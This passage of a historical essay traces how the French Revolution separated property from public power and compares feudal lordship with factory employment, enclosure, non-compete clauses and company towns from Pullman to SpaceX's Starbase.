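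The champart, a fixed share of the crop, was one of the heaviest dues. The committee presumed that the lord had once granted the land, so the peasant had to keep paying until he bought the due out. To escape, he had to prove that there had been no such grant, which was hard when it might have been made four hundred years earlier. For forced labour, the committee put the burden of proof on the lord.

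Paying for a right did not make it property. People who had bought an abolished right from the royal domain got a refund, but those who had bought one from another private person got nothing back. This is probably also why the deputies compensated office-holders but not the owners of courts. The Crown had sold the offices, so the state was returning money it had received.

On 3 May 1790 the Assembly fixed the price of buying out dues, in a decree printed in Archives parlementaires' *Texte du décret général sur le mode et le taux du rachat*. Buying out a due paid in money cost 20 times its yearly value, and one paid in produce 25 times. For example, a peasant might hold a field that produced grain worth 240 livres in an ordinary year and had last sold for 2,400 livres. The field carried two dues to the lord: a twelfth of the crop, called *champart*, worth 20 livres a year, and a twelfth of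 the price at every sale, called *lods et ventes*. Buying out the *champart* cost 25 × 20 = 500 livres. Buying out a sale due of this size cost half of one 200-livre payment, or 100 livres. The peasant had to buy out both at once, so he needed 600 livres, when a farm labourer earned about one livre a day.

The lord became an investor and lost almost nothing, since 500 livres lent at 4 per cent brought in the same 20 livres a year. Clère estimates that a village could easily owe 50,000 or 60,000 livres, more than twenty years of its direct taxes under the old system.

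### Refusal, and abolition without payment

Peasants mostly neither paid their dues nor bought them out. In the local studies that Markoff collected, nearly all the buy-outs in the Gironde took place in and around Bordeaux. In the Nord, middle-class owners and nobles, including the Duke of Orléans, made most of them. The deputy Henri Bouret complained in a speech of December 1793, printed as *Opinion de Bouret sur le mode d'exécution de la loi* (1912), that under this system one had to be rich to become free.

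Whole villages refused to pay. Some had a notary record the refusal, believing this made it legal. In June 1790 the commune of Nully, in the Haute-Marne, voted to stop paying, and just before the harvest its officers announced to the beat of a drum that no inhabitant was allowed to pay. The new elected judges still ruled for the lords, because the law supported the lords' claims. In June 1791 the Assembly repeated its position in an instruction to the country, saying that no man could ever have owned another, but that the nation had never meant to infringe the sacred rights of property.

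The war with Austria, which began in April 1792, changed what lawmakers needed from the villages. France was soon losing, and many peasants believed that a foreign victory would bring the dues back. In June a new legislature ended sale dues unless the lord could produce the original grant of land. On 25 August, two weeks after the fall of the monarchy, it applied the same rule to the champart and nearly all other dues. Most lords had only later acknowledgements by tenants, so shifting the burden of proof to them nearly amounted to abolition. On 17 July 1793 the Convention, the assembly that governed the new republic, abolished all the remaining dues without compensation and ordered the deeds burned. No deputy spoke against it. Clère attributes the law largely to the Convention's need for rural support in the war. Markoff's *The Abolition of Feudalism* (1996) argues more broadly that rebellious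 peasants and lawmakers pushed each other further than either had planned to go.

The Convention also had a legal argument. In *Propriété, politique et délimitation des groupes sociaux*, an article on ground rents, Rafe Blaufarb (2010) explains that the Convention's members accepted that most of the old leases had handed over land in return for yearly payments. But they denied that these were free exchanges, because lords and peasants had never bargained as equals. The committee in 1790 had only looked for a contract, while the Convention in 1793 asked whether the weaker party had had any choice.

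This second test is harder to apply, so the Convention looked at the wording of leases instead. It spared "purely" land rents but cancelled any rent whose lease contained feudal language, such as the word *cens*, a small due owed to a lord. Charles Prefosse, a lawyer in Cherbourg, had a ground rent of 400 livres that his father had bought in 1782. Earlier owners had sold it five times between 1696 and 1754, and it had become an ordinary investment. Holders like Prefosse petitioned the legislature for years, and the dispute was still going on in 1811. The Convention also left ordinary farm leases alone, although a landless man renting a farm from a rich one hardly bargained as an equal either.

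### Blaufarb's demarcation and Piketty's objection

In *The Great Demarcation* (2016), Blaufarb argues that the Revolution invented modern property by separating it from public power. Private people could no longer own courts or offices. The state gave up the Crown's claim to be the superior lord of the kingdom's land, so that it governed the country without owning it. Blaufarb thinks it misleading to speak of ownership in France before 1789, if ownership means having something entirely to oneself. Jean-Étienne Portalis, who helped draft the Civil Code of 1804, summed up the new order by saying that property belongs to the citizen and the power to govern ("empire") to the sovereign.

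Blaufarb traces the idea of separating property from public power to sixteenth- and early seventeenth-century jurists such as Jean Bodin, who held that a king's power lay in making law and that his subjects' goods were their own. The French historian Bernard Gainot (2017), reviewing Blaufarb's book, calls the plan for a total separation utopian. He adds that feudal language in everyday dealings was often just the normal way of talking about land and did not express domination, as Prefosse's rent also suggests.

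The French economist Thomas Piketty recommends Blaufarb's book, on Five Books' *Books by Rafe Blaufarb*, for showing how hard it was to define legitimate property when property and political rights were so entangled. In *Capital and Ideology* (2020), he places 1789 in a long history of "inequality regimes", the institutions and ideas that societies use to justify their inequalities. Before the Revolution, nobles and clergy justified their wealth by the protection and spiritual guidance they were supposed to provide. After it, France became what Piketty calls a proprietarian society, in which everyone had the same right to own things and the law protected what people already had, with few questions about how they had got it. Piketty thinks the lawmakers feared that if they began asking such questions, they would never find a place to stop.

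Piketty's figures for Paris show the richest 1 per cent holding about 55 per cent of private wealth in 1780, 49 per cent in 1810 and 67 per cent in 1910. After a small dip, wealth therefore became more concentrated than it had been under the old nobility. The buy-out scheme of 1790 fits his reading well, since it was meant to turn a lord's dues into capital at full value, but the law of 1793 fits less well because it abolished the dues without compensation. Lords who stayed in France did keep the farms and woods they held directly, however, and the richest people in Paris by 1910 owed much of their money to industry and finance. The Revolution's laws allowed this concentration, but the figures cannot show that they caused it. In *About Capital, Socialism and Ideology*, Piketty (2021) stresses the project's many limitations and presents it mainly as a way to encourage more research.

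Blaufarb reviewed *Capital and Ideology* favourably, but in *Against Hereditary Rights* he blames inheritance more than the right to property as such. The revolutionaries eventually made parents divide their estates equally among all their children, which helped younger sons and daughters but did nothing about the gap between rich and poor families. Blaufarb points out that the Declaration of the Rights of Man, which the Assembly adopted in August 1789, calls property sacred but never calls it inheritable. Inheritance survived through habit and interest, and left "a germ of aristocracy" in the new order. On this view, Piketty's remedy, a progressive wealth tax to fund a capital grant for every young adult, would complete the work of 1789.

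### Has the line held?

If Blaufarb's account is right, calling capital feudal means either that lawmakers never finished separating property from power over people, or that owners are now rejoining the two.

There is a good case that the separation was always incomplete. The American philosopher Morris Cohen argued in 1927 that owning things that others need gives the owner power over them. After 1790, for example, villagers no longer had to use the former lord's mill, but if it was the only one within a morning's walk, they probably went on using it at a price the owner chose. The Convention's reasoning in 1793 supports this view, since many modern contracts are between unequal parties too.

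This argument is far too broad. It also applies to the owner of the only well, the only house to let or the only pharmacy in town, and if all of them are feudal lords, the word is no longer informative. The argument also leaves out what the villagers gained when the monopoly ended. A neighbour could now build a second mill, and the lord could no longer have his own judge punish people for using it.

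Spitz gives *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) as an example of owners taking back public power. A narrow majority of the United States Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private development scheme and entrust the expropriation to a private body. Compulsory purchase is clearly a public power, and here it served economic development instead of a road or a park. But the city had only lent the private body this power, for one project. Unlike a French lord with his court, the body could not sell the power or leave it to an heir. The homeowners could also challenge the decision up to the Supreme Court.

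Large fortunes, even inherited ones, are not enough to show that capital owners resemble feudal lords, since Piketty's data show wealth in Paris becoming more unequal after lords had lost their courts. Money buys influence over people who hold public power, which is most of what worries Kotkin and Hightower. A donor who pays for a politician's campaign may get the laws he wants, but voters can remove the politician, and the donor then has to start again with someone else. Montesquieu, by contrast, owned his public office, and the king could have taken it from him only by convicting him of a crime or buying it back.

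## The factory and Marx's comparison with the fief

French lawmakers took the courts away from landowners but left employers in charge of their workshops. In June 1791 they banned workers from joining together to bargain over pay. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that the leadership of industry belongs to capital, just as "the functions of general and judge" belonged to landed property in feudal times.

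### Why the owner gives the orders

Marx's argument begins with hiring. An employer who takes on a hundred people makes a separate contract with each and pays each person for what one person can do alone. But people often produce more together. A dozen masons who stand in a row and pass stones along get them to the top of a ladder sooner than if each man climbed up and down with his own load. The employer pays nothing for this gain, because no worker could sell it individually.

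Large-scale joint work needs someone to direct it, as an orchestra needs a conductor. An employer, however, directs it to make a profit, so he wants as much work as he can get for the wages he pays. Workers resist this, and their resistance grows with their numbers. Marx therefore thought that an employer's control served two purposes. It coordinated the work, which would be necessary whoever owned the tools, and it overcame the workers' resistance, which was necessary only because their interests were opposed to the owner's. He called the form of this control despotic and compared managers and foremen to the officers and sergeants of an army.

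Finally, Marx argued that a man runs industry because he is a capitalist, and does not become a capitalist by being good at running industry. The right to give orders comes with owning the building and the machines. A lord likewise judged his villagers because he had inherited or bought the manor, whether or not he knew any law. In a footnote, Marx mocked the followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who held that society would always need "lords of capital". He said the same reasoning would prove that society would always need feudal lords.

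A factory's need for direction does not by itself justify the owner's authority, because the director need not be the owner. Marx cited a magazine, the *Spectator*, which had admitted that workers' associations could run shops and mills successfully but complained that they left no clear place for masters. Worker-owned firms have still remained rare. Economists usually explain this by saying that workers have little money to invest, and that putting their savings into the firm that already pays their wages is risky.

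The comparison is weaker as history. Landowners had the powers of general and judge in eleventh-century Burgundy, but in thirteenth-century England the king's courts dealt with most serious crime. The managers and foremen whom Marx calls officers and sergeants also differ from a lord's vassals. A foreman gets a wage instead of land, and the owner can dismiss him, so he has no base from which to defy his employer as the barons defied King John.

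### Free to leave, with nothing to live on

Marx called factory workers, unlike serfs, free in two senses. They could lawfully sell their labour to anyone, and they were "free" of any land, tools or materials with which to make a living themselves.

The second kind of freedom explains why a factory owner can do without a manor court. Merton College needed extra-economic coercion to make a villein work two days a week, because he could live from his own 12 acres. A mill worker with no land seeks work at the factory because he has to buy food.

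Marx thought that wages hide how much of a worker's labour goes to the employer. A villein spent some days on his own strips and others on the lord's fields, so he knew how much he was giving up. In Marx's example, a worker produces six shillings' worth of value in a twelve-hour day and is paid three. He works six hours for himself and six for his employer, but his pay seems to cover all twelve. This calculation assumes that labour alone creates new value. Most economists reject that assumption because they think machines and the people who finance them contribute too. Marx's point that wages hide the split does not depend on the assumption, because few employees know how much their work adds to their firm's income.

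Economists of Marx's time tended to say that some people had saved and become owners while others had spent everything and become workers. Marx thought that the powerful had in fact separated English country people from the land, a process he called "primitive accumulation". Landlords cleared villages for sheep from the late fifteenth century, and the Crown gave away or sold cheaply the land it took from the monasteries. In 1660 landowners in Parliament abolished their own feudal obligations to the king, replaced his lost income with a tax on drink, and kept the land as full owners. Nearly the reverse happened in France, where the peasants eventually kept their fields and the lords lost their dues.

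### What enclosure did

Marx's best-known example is enclosure, the replacement of shared rights over land by separate private farms. Under the old system, a farmer owned scattered strips in large open fields. Villagers could graze animals there after the harvest, and on the common land they could cut turf for fuel or dig clay for building. Between 1750 and 1830, landowners in thousands of parishes obtained acts of Parliament to end this system. Critics of digital platforms now use the word "enclosure" for the collection of user data.

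The enclosure procedure favoured large landowners. Parliament generally wanted the consent of the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land by value, so one large owner could outvote dozens of small ones. Commissioners then heard claims and redistributed the land. English villagers who had used the common by custom often got nothing, partly because they lacked the kind of documents with which French lords had won lawsuits before 1789.

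Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, follow earlier research in putting the cost of enclosure at £12 an acre or more. A farmer with 20 acres would have owed about £240 at once, almost five years' income. After enclosure, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire.

Marx called enclosure robbery. Most historians now think that the enclosure commissioners were honest and careful, so the word is wrong if it means that they broke the law. The English historian E. P. Thompson made a version of the charge that is harder to answer. He agreed that enclosure followed fair rules of property, but pointed out that property owners had written the rules.

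The effect of enclosure on farming is difficult to measure because the parishes that applied were probably the ones with most to gain. A parliamentary committee, typically of local members, checked each bill against a long list of procedural rules, and some committees passed more bills than others. Heldring and colleagues therefore used the success rate of bills from nearby parishes to predict whether a given parish would be enclosed, since that rate should have little to do with the quality of the parish's own land.

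They found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent and the Gini coefficient for land by 22 points. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The average parish stood at 0.74. The estimated effects on yields and inequality apply to parishes where the ease of passage through Parliament determined whether they were enclosed. For the average parish, they estimate that the gain in yields was 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or about 10 per cent. Their separate data on individual plots show rents rising by about a quarter.

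The economic historian Robert Allen had earlier found almost no gain. In 1982 he compared 231 farms and saw no significant difference in productivity, and in 1992 he put the increase in wheat yields at 1.9 per cent. If rents rose while harvests did not, landowners gained only what others lost, but if Heldring and colleagues are right, there was also more grain to share out. Villagers lost their rights in either case, and the inequality figure probably understates their loss, because it covers plots of land and leaves out people who had only ever had the use of the common. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Heldring and colleagues cite research showing that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in enclosed Northamptonshire parishes and did not change in the others.

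The evidence that enclosure supplied the factories with workers is weaker. More people left enclosed parishes, and they were more likely than other migrants to go to industrial areas. But Heldring and colleagues think this was mostly because enclosed parishes tended to be nearer to those areas, and the migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing. England's population also grew from about 6 million in 1750 to nearly 17 million in 1850, so many more people would have been landless even without enclosure. This fits Domar's hypothesis, which implies that landowners don't need serfs once no free land is left.

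### Property as power over people

Marx's distinction between economic pressure and force is open to the objection that economic pressure itself depends on legal force. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale considered a worker with no money who refuses every job. He has to eat, but all the food in the country belongs to somebody, and the law forbids him to take it. He could grow his own, but the fields have owners too. He could make things to sell, but he would need machines, and their owners would usually require him to give up any claim to what he made. So he ends up working for one owner or another. Hale concluded that property law, as well as hunger, compels him to work. On this view a factory owner needs no bailiff because the police enforce his property rights.

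Hale also thought workers coerce owners. An employer would feed his workers in any case, as he feeds his horses, because hungry ones work badly. He gives them more than that only because he is generous or afraid they will leave or stop work. Hale did not mean to condemn either side. He thought a shopkeeper who wanted five cents for a bag of peanuts was using the same kind of pressure on a very small scale.

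In his post *Are Markets Coercive?* on the bleedingheartlibertarian newsletter, the American philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that Hale's argument proves too much, because it applies equally to people's rights over their own bodies. The law lets a healthy person refuse to donate a kidney, and by Hale's reasoning that person is coercing the patient who will die without it. Hale might have accepted this, since he wanted "coercion" to be a neutral word. But then his argument cannot show that factories are especially like manors. Hale himself wrote that handing a plant over to public officials or a union would move the constraint to other people without reducing it.

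Zwolinski would keep the word "coercion" and judge how much it matters in each case by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. By these standards, a worker with ten possible employers is in a very different position from a villein, while a worker in a town where one firm owns the houses and the only factory is much closer to one.

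Morris Cohen's *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) took up the same problem as Hale. Cohen's general claim, that owning what others need gives the owner power over them, applies to every shop and house. His argument about large owners was more precise. When a court allows a gas company a return of 6 per cent, he argued, it gives the company a share of goods that people have yet to produce, which resembles a power to tax. In his view, an owner who can claim such a share and also command large numbers of people who need work has the essence of political sovereignty.

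Cohen's main example was a 1923 Supreme Court decision that struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia on the ground that it interfered with freedom of contract. Cohen thought the judges had in effect transferred part of the state's authority to employers, who could now pay less than people needed to live on. He added that employers could also dismiss anyone who wanted to join a union. Employers did have this power, but it did not last. Congress protected unions in 1935 and the Court reversed itself on minimum wages in 1937, whereas French lords kept their courts until the Revolution.

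The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied the idea to the modern workplace in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no right to an explanation. Most American workplaces fit this definition. Employers there can usually dismiss people for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, including what they post online at the weekend. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to pay warehouse workers for time spent queuing for a security search, which the workers said took about 25 minutes a day.

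Anderson accepts that employers cannot imprison anyone and that their heaviest penalty is dismissal, which she compares to exile. The American economist Michael Munger, reviewing the book, accused her of "cherry-picking a bit" when she compared coercion at work with coercion by the state. He agrees that circumstances can be coercive, as unequal bargaining power shows, but he thinks Anderson goes too far. Unlike Hale's definition, hers distinguishes an employer from a shopkeeper, who does not tell customers when they may use the toilet. But it also fits an army, a monastery and a strict school, so meeting it is not enough to make an employer feudal.

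### The right to quit

The main objection to the likeness that Marx, Cohen and Anderson describe, and a strong one, is that an employee can quit, while a villein needed his lord's consent to leave. In 2024 an average of more than three million Americans a month quit their jobs.

Anderson replies that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She is right that being able to leave does not change the nature of the authority, but it does affect how badly those in authority can behave, and changing jobs is much easier than changing countries. Marx's answer was that a worker can leave any one employer but not employers as a class. This was largely true in 1867 and is less so where people have pensions or unemployment pay. Marx's answer also leaves out the value of being able to choose among employers. English villeins gained most after the Black Death, when lords had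 to compete for them, although they still had to live under some lord.

The right to quit was incomplete when Marx was writing. Until 1875 an English worker who walked out before the end of his contract was committing a crime, and magistrates could fine or imprison him. An employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in a 2013 study that there were about 10,000 prosecutions a year under these laws. Employers in textiles, iron and coal prosecuted more when business was good, when workers could most easily have found better pay elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose faster in the counties that had seen the most prosecutions. The threat of prosecution had therefore been holding down pay in the industries Marx took as his model of purely economic pressure.

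Employers can also set wages without the help of criminal law if workers are slow to leave. Suppose a factory employs 100 people at $20 an hour and has to raise its offer by 10.5 cents to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, the extra person costs about $20.10 an hour in wages plus $10.50 in raises for the rest, so the owner will hire only if the newcomer brings in at least $30.60 an hour. Everyone then earns about 65 cents for each dollar that the last person hired adds to the firm's income. If workers left at once for any better offer, competition would push that figure close to a dollar.

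Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in 2022 that the average for American manufacturing plants was 65 cents. Other studies of the American economy find a smaller gap. The missing 35 cents looks rather like the third of his crop that Richard at Mere owed the lord of Borley, but Richard's dues included rent for his land, while the 35 cents is what is left after allowing for the machines' contribution. Nobody forces the worker to accept the lower wage, but he may have a short commute or a sick parent nearby, or he may not know what other firms pay. The owner gets the extra income because people find it hard to leave.

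Some employers use contracts to make leaving harder. A non-compete clause bars employees from joining or starting a rival business, usually for a set time and within a set area. Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed 11,505 American workers in 2014 and found that about 18 per cent were bound by one. Only a tenth of those bound had negotiated over the clause, and about a third had first seen it after accepting the job. Non-competes are most common in well-paid jobs, where employers say the clauses protect trade secrets and investment in training. Those reasons hardly explain why the sandwich chain Jimmy John's barred its staff from working for nearby sandwich shops, a practice it gave up in 2016 under pressure from state officials.

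The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, tried to ban nearly all non-competes. According to its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), it published the rule in May 2024, and the ban was to start that September. Only senior executives' existing clauses would have stayed in force. Employers sued, and a federal court in Texas set the rule aside as arbitrary and beyond the FTC's powers. In September 2025, under a new administration, the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop their appeals, and on 12 February 2026 they removed the rule from the federal code.

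After the FTC's ban on non-competes failed, the question went back to Congress and the states. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes a wave of state laws limiting the clauses for healthcare workers. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, while Florida in 2025 allowed employers to bind some highly paid staff for up to four years. In October 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced a bill in the House to ban non-competes for workers earning less than $100,000, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, co-sponsored it. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026).

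A non-compete has some of the effect of the ban on villeins leaving the manor, because a court can order a former employee to stop working for a rival. But it binds only the people who signed it, not their children, and it usually expires after a year or two. The worker can also move to a different trade, though his skills may be worth much less there.

### Where the factory resembles the manor

The factory most resembles the manor in the owner's need for people. Merton College needed villagers to grow its grain at Cuxham, and a nineteenth-century mill earned nothing when its workers stayed at home. This need gives workers power as a group, as Hale saw, because an owner can replace one weaver in a morning but has trouble replacing all of them in a strike. Villeins had a similar power after 1349, when there was nobody to take over an empty holding.

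The factory owner's public power only partly resembled a feudal lord's. Marx described factory rules under which the employer acted as a private lawmaker, with a book of fines for lateness and mistakes, much like a manor court. But the employer had no right to hang thieves, which the prior of Christ Church had at Borley. From 1833, government inspectors could also enter textile mills and prosecute the owners.

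Workers' freedom to leave legally distinguishes the factory from the fief, though the difference is less complete in practice, especially before 1875 and for people under a non-compete today. Marx himself distinguished them by how income is taken. A lord could demand dues without offering a job or any goods in return, while a factory owner has to pay wages and then find buyers for what the workers make. Employers' power over wages narrows this difference, but that power comes from a shortage of rival employers and would shrink if more opened nearby.

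Factory owners are also much less secure than lords. Cohen observed that the same kind of talent that won the American financier Jay Gould his railways allowed another financier, Edward Harriman, to take control of them from Gould's sons. English landed families had avoided such losses for centuries because the law made their estates hard to sell. Cohen thought they resisted simpler land law because if anyone could buy their land, they would lose it and their political power with it.

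## Company towns from Pullman to Starbase

A mill owner of the kind Marx described gave orders only during working hours. Some American employers also owned their workers' houses, the streets between them and the only shops, which made them much more like the lord of a manor. The most famous of these company towns was Pullman, Illinois, and the newest is Starbase, Texas, a city that employees of the rocket company SpaceX voted to create in 2025.

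### Who ran Pullman

George Pullman made his money from railway sleeping cars. In 1880 his company began building a factory and a town of brick houses on pasture about ten miles from Chicago. By September 1884 more than 8,000 people lived there. The American economist Richard Ely described the town in *Pullman* (1885) after a ten-day visit, which was also his honeymoon. Residents were so wary of talking to him that he kept taking his wife's boots to different shoemakers to have buttons sewn on, because a shoemaker could hardly avoid chatting with a customer.

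The company and its sister firm, the Pullman Land Association, owned all the land and every building. The cheapest two-room flat rented for $4.50 a month and the largest house for $100, but most tenants paid between $14 and $25. A five-room cottage rented for $17 a month, or 12 per cent a year, before upkeep, of the $1,700 at which the company valued it. That valuation was generous, since it included the profits of the company's own brickyard and priced the land at about 25 times what it had cost. A mechanic on $2.50 a day earned $65 in a month of 26 working days, and the cottage's rent took about a quarter of that. An unskilled labourer earned $1.30 a day and lived in the cheap flats, which the company kept largely out of sight.

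Every lease in Pullman let the company evict the tenant at ten days' notice without giving a reason. Shops could open only in the company's two commercial buildings, and the only bar was in its hotel, although thirty more stood just outside the town. The one church building stood empty because no congregation could pay the rent, and the company refused an offer of $2,000 a year from the Presbyterians. The town had no newspaper. When a Baptist minister defended a family the company had evicted, his congregation gradually left.

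Pullman was legally part of the township of Hyde Park, which left almost everything there to the company. The township's clerk and treasurer were company officers. All but one member of the local school board were officers of the company or of another firm with Pullman's name. During Ely's visit, a manager who wanted a census simply told a subordinate to take one.

Ely complained that the company did everything for Pullman's residents and let them do nothing for themselves. He thought the town "un-American" and called it "benevolent, well wishing feudalism", a phrase that an American journalist turned in 1902 into a forecast for the whole country. He did not complain of hardship. He judged that wages matched those nearby, and he reported about seven deaths a year per thousand people, against fifteen in the rest of Hyde Park, though a new town full of working-age people would have had a low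 death rate anyway.

The word "feudalism" only partly fits Ely's evidence. He had found public power in private hands, which is feudalism in the political sense. But he compared Pullman with Bismarck and Tsar Alexander II, who governed centralised states through salaried officials. George Pullman governed his town in the same way, and he had no vassals with land of their own who might defy him. Elsewhere in the article Ely calls the town a despotism, which is more accurate.

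### The strike of 1894

A depression began in 1893 and railways stopped ordering cars. Between July and November the company laid off more than half of its workers, and it rehired many of them at lower pay. The pay cuts averaged about 25 per cent, but rents stayed the same. For the mechanic in the $17 cottage, a full month's pay would have fallen from $65 to about $49, and rent would have taken 35 per cent of it instead of 26.

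George Pullman argued that he was already building cars at a loss to keep the shops open, and that his businesses as landlord and employer were separate. The houses returned 3.82 per cent a year, when he had planned on 6, and by the spring tenants owed about $70,000 in unpaid rent, so he seems to have made little from the houses. But the federal commission that investigated the strike found that, not counting the parks and good drains, Pullman's rents were 20 to 25 per cent above those for similar homes in the area. Ten years earlier, Ely had put them at about three fifths of Chicago's. The commission also found that in the year to July 1894 the wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million while dividends rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million. The strike explains some of the fall in the wage bill.

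The company could keep paying dividends because much of its income came from running sleeping cars it had already built. It could manage without most of its car builders for months, so they were in a weaker position than the villagers of Cuxham after the plague.

In May 1894 the company laid off three members of a committee that had asked for the old wages back, and on 11 May most of the workforce walked out. In their statement, to which the National Humanities Center's *The Pullman Strike, 1894* directs readers, the strikers complained that George Pullman paid out wages with one hand, as the car company, and took them back with the other, as the land association. On 26 June the American Railway Union, whose members worked on the trains, began refusing to handle Pullman cars. The boycott hit the part of the business that was still making money, and within days about 125,000 railwaymen had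 stopped work.

On 2 July a federal court forbade the union's leaders to encourage the boycott. The next day President Grover Cleveland ordered troops to Chicago against the wishes of the governor of Illinois, arguing that the boycott was stopping the mail and interstate trade. Riots followed. The commission counted 12 people shot dead around Chicago, and historians usually put the national total at about thirty. The boycott collapsed within weeks. In August the shops reopened for men who promised to stay out of the union. Its president, Eugene Debs, later went to prison for six months for defying the court.

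### The courts and the company town

The attorney general of Illinois, Maurice Moloney, sued the Pullman company to make it justify its right to own a town. At the time, a corporation could do only what its charter allowed, and Pullman's charter allowed it to make, buy and sell railway cars and to hold the land it needed for that. The company argued that it had needed the town because skilled workers would not have come to a place with fewer than 25 houses within two miles.

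The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, decided on 24 October 1898. The majority pointed out that the factory stood on a railway line a few miles from a rich city, so builders and shopkeepers would have come without the company's help. They called a town with a single corporate owner "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". They also objected that a corporation never dies, so its land never passes to heirs and may never come up for sale, as with Merton College's centuries of ownership at Cuxham.

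The Pullman company had sold its houses by about 1907, but it kept its Chicago office block and its right to sell wine on trains. The ruling that required the sale depended on the wording of one charter and on the town being close to Chicago. The judges accepted that a remote mine or sawmill might have to house its workers, and some states were already granting charters for any lawful business. In 1922–23 about half of the country's soft-coal miners still lived in company houses, including almost 80 per cent of those in West Virginia.

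Coal companies in Pennsylvania had something closer to a lord's own police. From the 1860s the state let railway companies, and later mining companies, choose and pay men who had full police powers over the public. Each man's commission cost the company one dollar. This resembles the French king's sale of offices, except that the governor could cancel the commissions, as Governor Gifford Pinchot did in 1931.

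Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, took a case about company towns to the U.S. Supreme Court. During the Second World War, she was handing out religious literature near the post office in Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the whole town, including the sidewalks, and its notices forbade handing out literature there without written permission. A deputy sheriff whom the company paid to police the town arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespass.

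In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to three. Alabama had argued that a company may control people in its town as a householder controls guests. Justice Hugo Black answered that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's rights limit what he can do with it. Because Chickasaw worked like any other town, he reasoned, its residents had the same freedom of the press and religion as anyone else, and Alabama could not use its criminal law to help the company take that away. The ruling left Gulf Shipbuilding with its houses, shops and deputy. Justice Stanley Reed, dissenting, objected that people could now stay on private land against the owner's will as long as they were preaching.

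The Court extended this reasoning in 1968, when it protected union pickets in a shopping centre. In 1972 it refused the same protection to people handing out anti-war leaflets in a mall in Portland, Oregon, and in 1976 it said the 1968 decision no longer stood. Since then the First Amendment has bound a private owner only if he runs something like a whole town. In 2019 the Court said that the owner must be doing a job that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. Very few businesses meet that test, and a year later a federal appeals court ruled that YouTube does not. The law therefore still treats a company that governs a town as a kind of government, but it avoids the problem with the broader versions of Cohen's argument, which treated every powerful owner as one.

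### Starbase

Company towns are largely a thing of the past, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Marsh v. Alabama*. But SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has revived something like one on the Texas coast near the Mexican border, where it builds and launches its largest rockets. In December 2024 several SpaceX employees petitioned for a vote on turning the site into a city, and in February 2025 the county's top elected official approved the vote (The Texas Tribune, 2025). SpaceX owned all but about 10 of the roughly 250 lots inside the proposed limits, according to Fortune's *Musk's SpaceX moves closer to creating its own Starbase city* (2025).

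Residents voted 212 to 6 on 3 May 2025 to create the City of Starbase (*SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase*, The Texas Tribune, 2025). Only 283 people were eligible to vote, because most of the more than 3,400 employees and contractors at the site lived elsewhere.

Unlike Pullman, Starbase is a real local government. A small Texas city can tax property, regulate building and run a court for offences punishable only by a fine. By September 2026 the city had about 500 residents and was advertising for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor (Koithan, *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government*, 2026). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (2026) reports that city officials control the road to a public beach and a nature reserve during launches. They also want to add 7,133 acres to the city's 927,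 according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, although the state and federal governments own more than half of that land.

Two of the three members of Starbase's city commission work for SpaceX. The mayor, Bobby Peden, is a vice president for testing and launches, and Jordan Buss is a senior director for environment, health and safety. The third commissioner works for a pharmaceutical company. Greenwood (2026) took these details from the city's website for *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*. Texas law normally requires local officials to step aside when a decision affects a business that pays them. But they don't have to when a majority of the body declares the same kind of interest, so the rule is weakest where one company employs most of the commission.

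In 2026 SpaceX planned a $24 billion data centre and gas power plant on about 445 acres in Brownsville, the city next to Starbase, which had halted new data centres. In late August, after a six-hour meeting, Brownsville's commissioners voted unanimously to remove the land from the city in return for up to $220 million for water projects. The mayor said he had not felt comfortable but that the city had no choice, according to KRGV's *I did not feel comfortable* (2026). The site is now part of Starbase, where Brownsville's moratorium does not apply.

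SpaceX then asked for a ten-year exemption from all property tax on the project. Cameron County, which has its own property tax, voted 3–2 in November against discussing the request (Edwards 2026, *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*). Starbase's commission will consider an exemption from the city's tax on 9 December 2026.

On the same day, SpaceX has to persuade a county planning board in Cochise County, Arizona, to permit an even larger data centre. The state's attorney general has asked the board to wait until state and federal agencies have reviewed the plan, according to Giella (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*. SpaceX is equally rich in both states, but in Starbase most of the people it has to persuade are its own employees.

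### Leaving, and appealing to someone higher

The buyer of an English manor also acquired the right to hold its court. If SpaceX sold its land, the buyer would get the houses and launch pads but no seat on the city commission. Peden and Buss hold their offices because residents elected them, unopposed, in 2025, and residents can vote them out.

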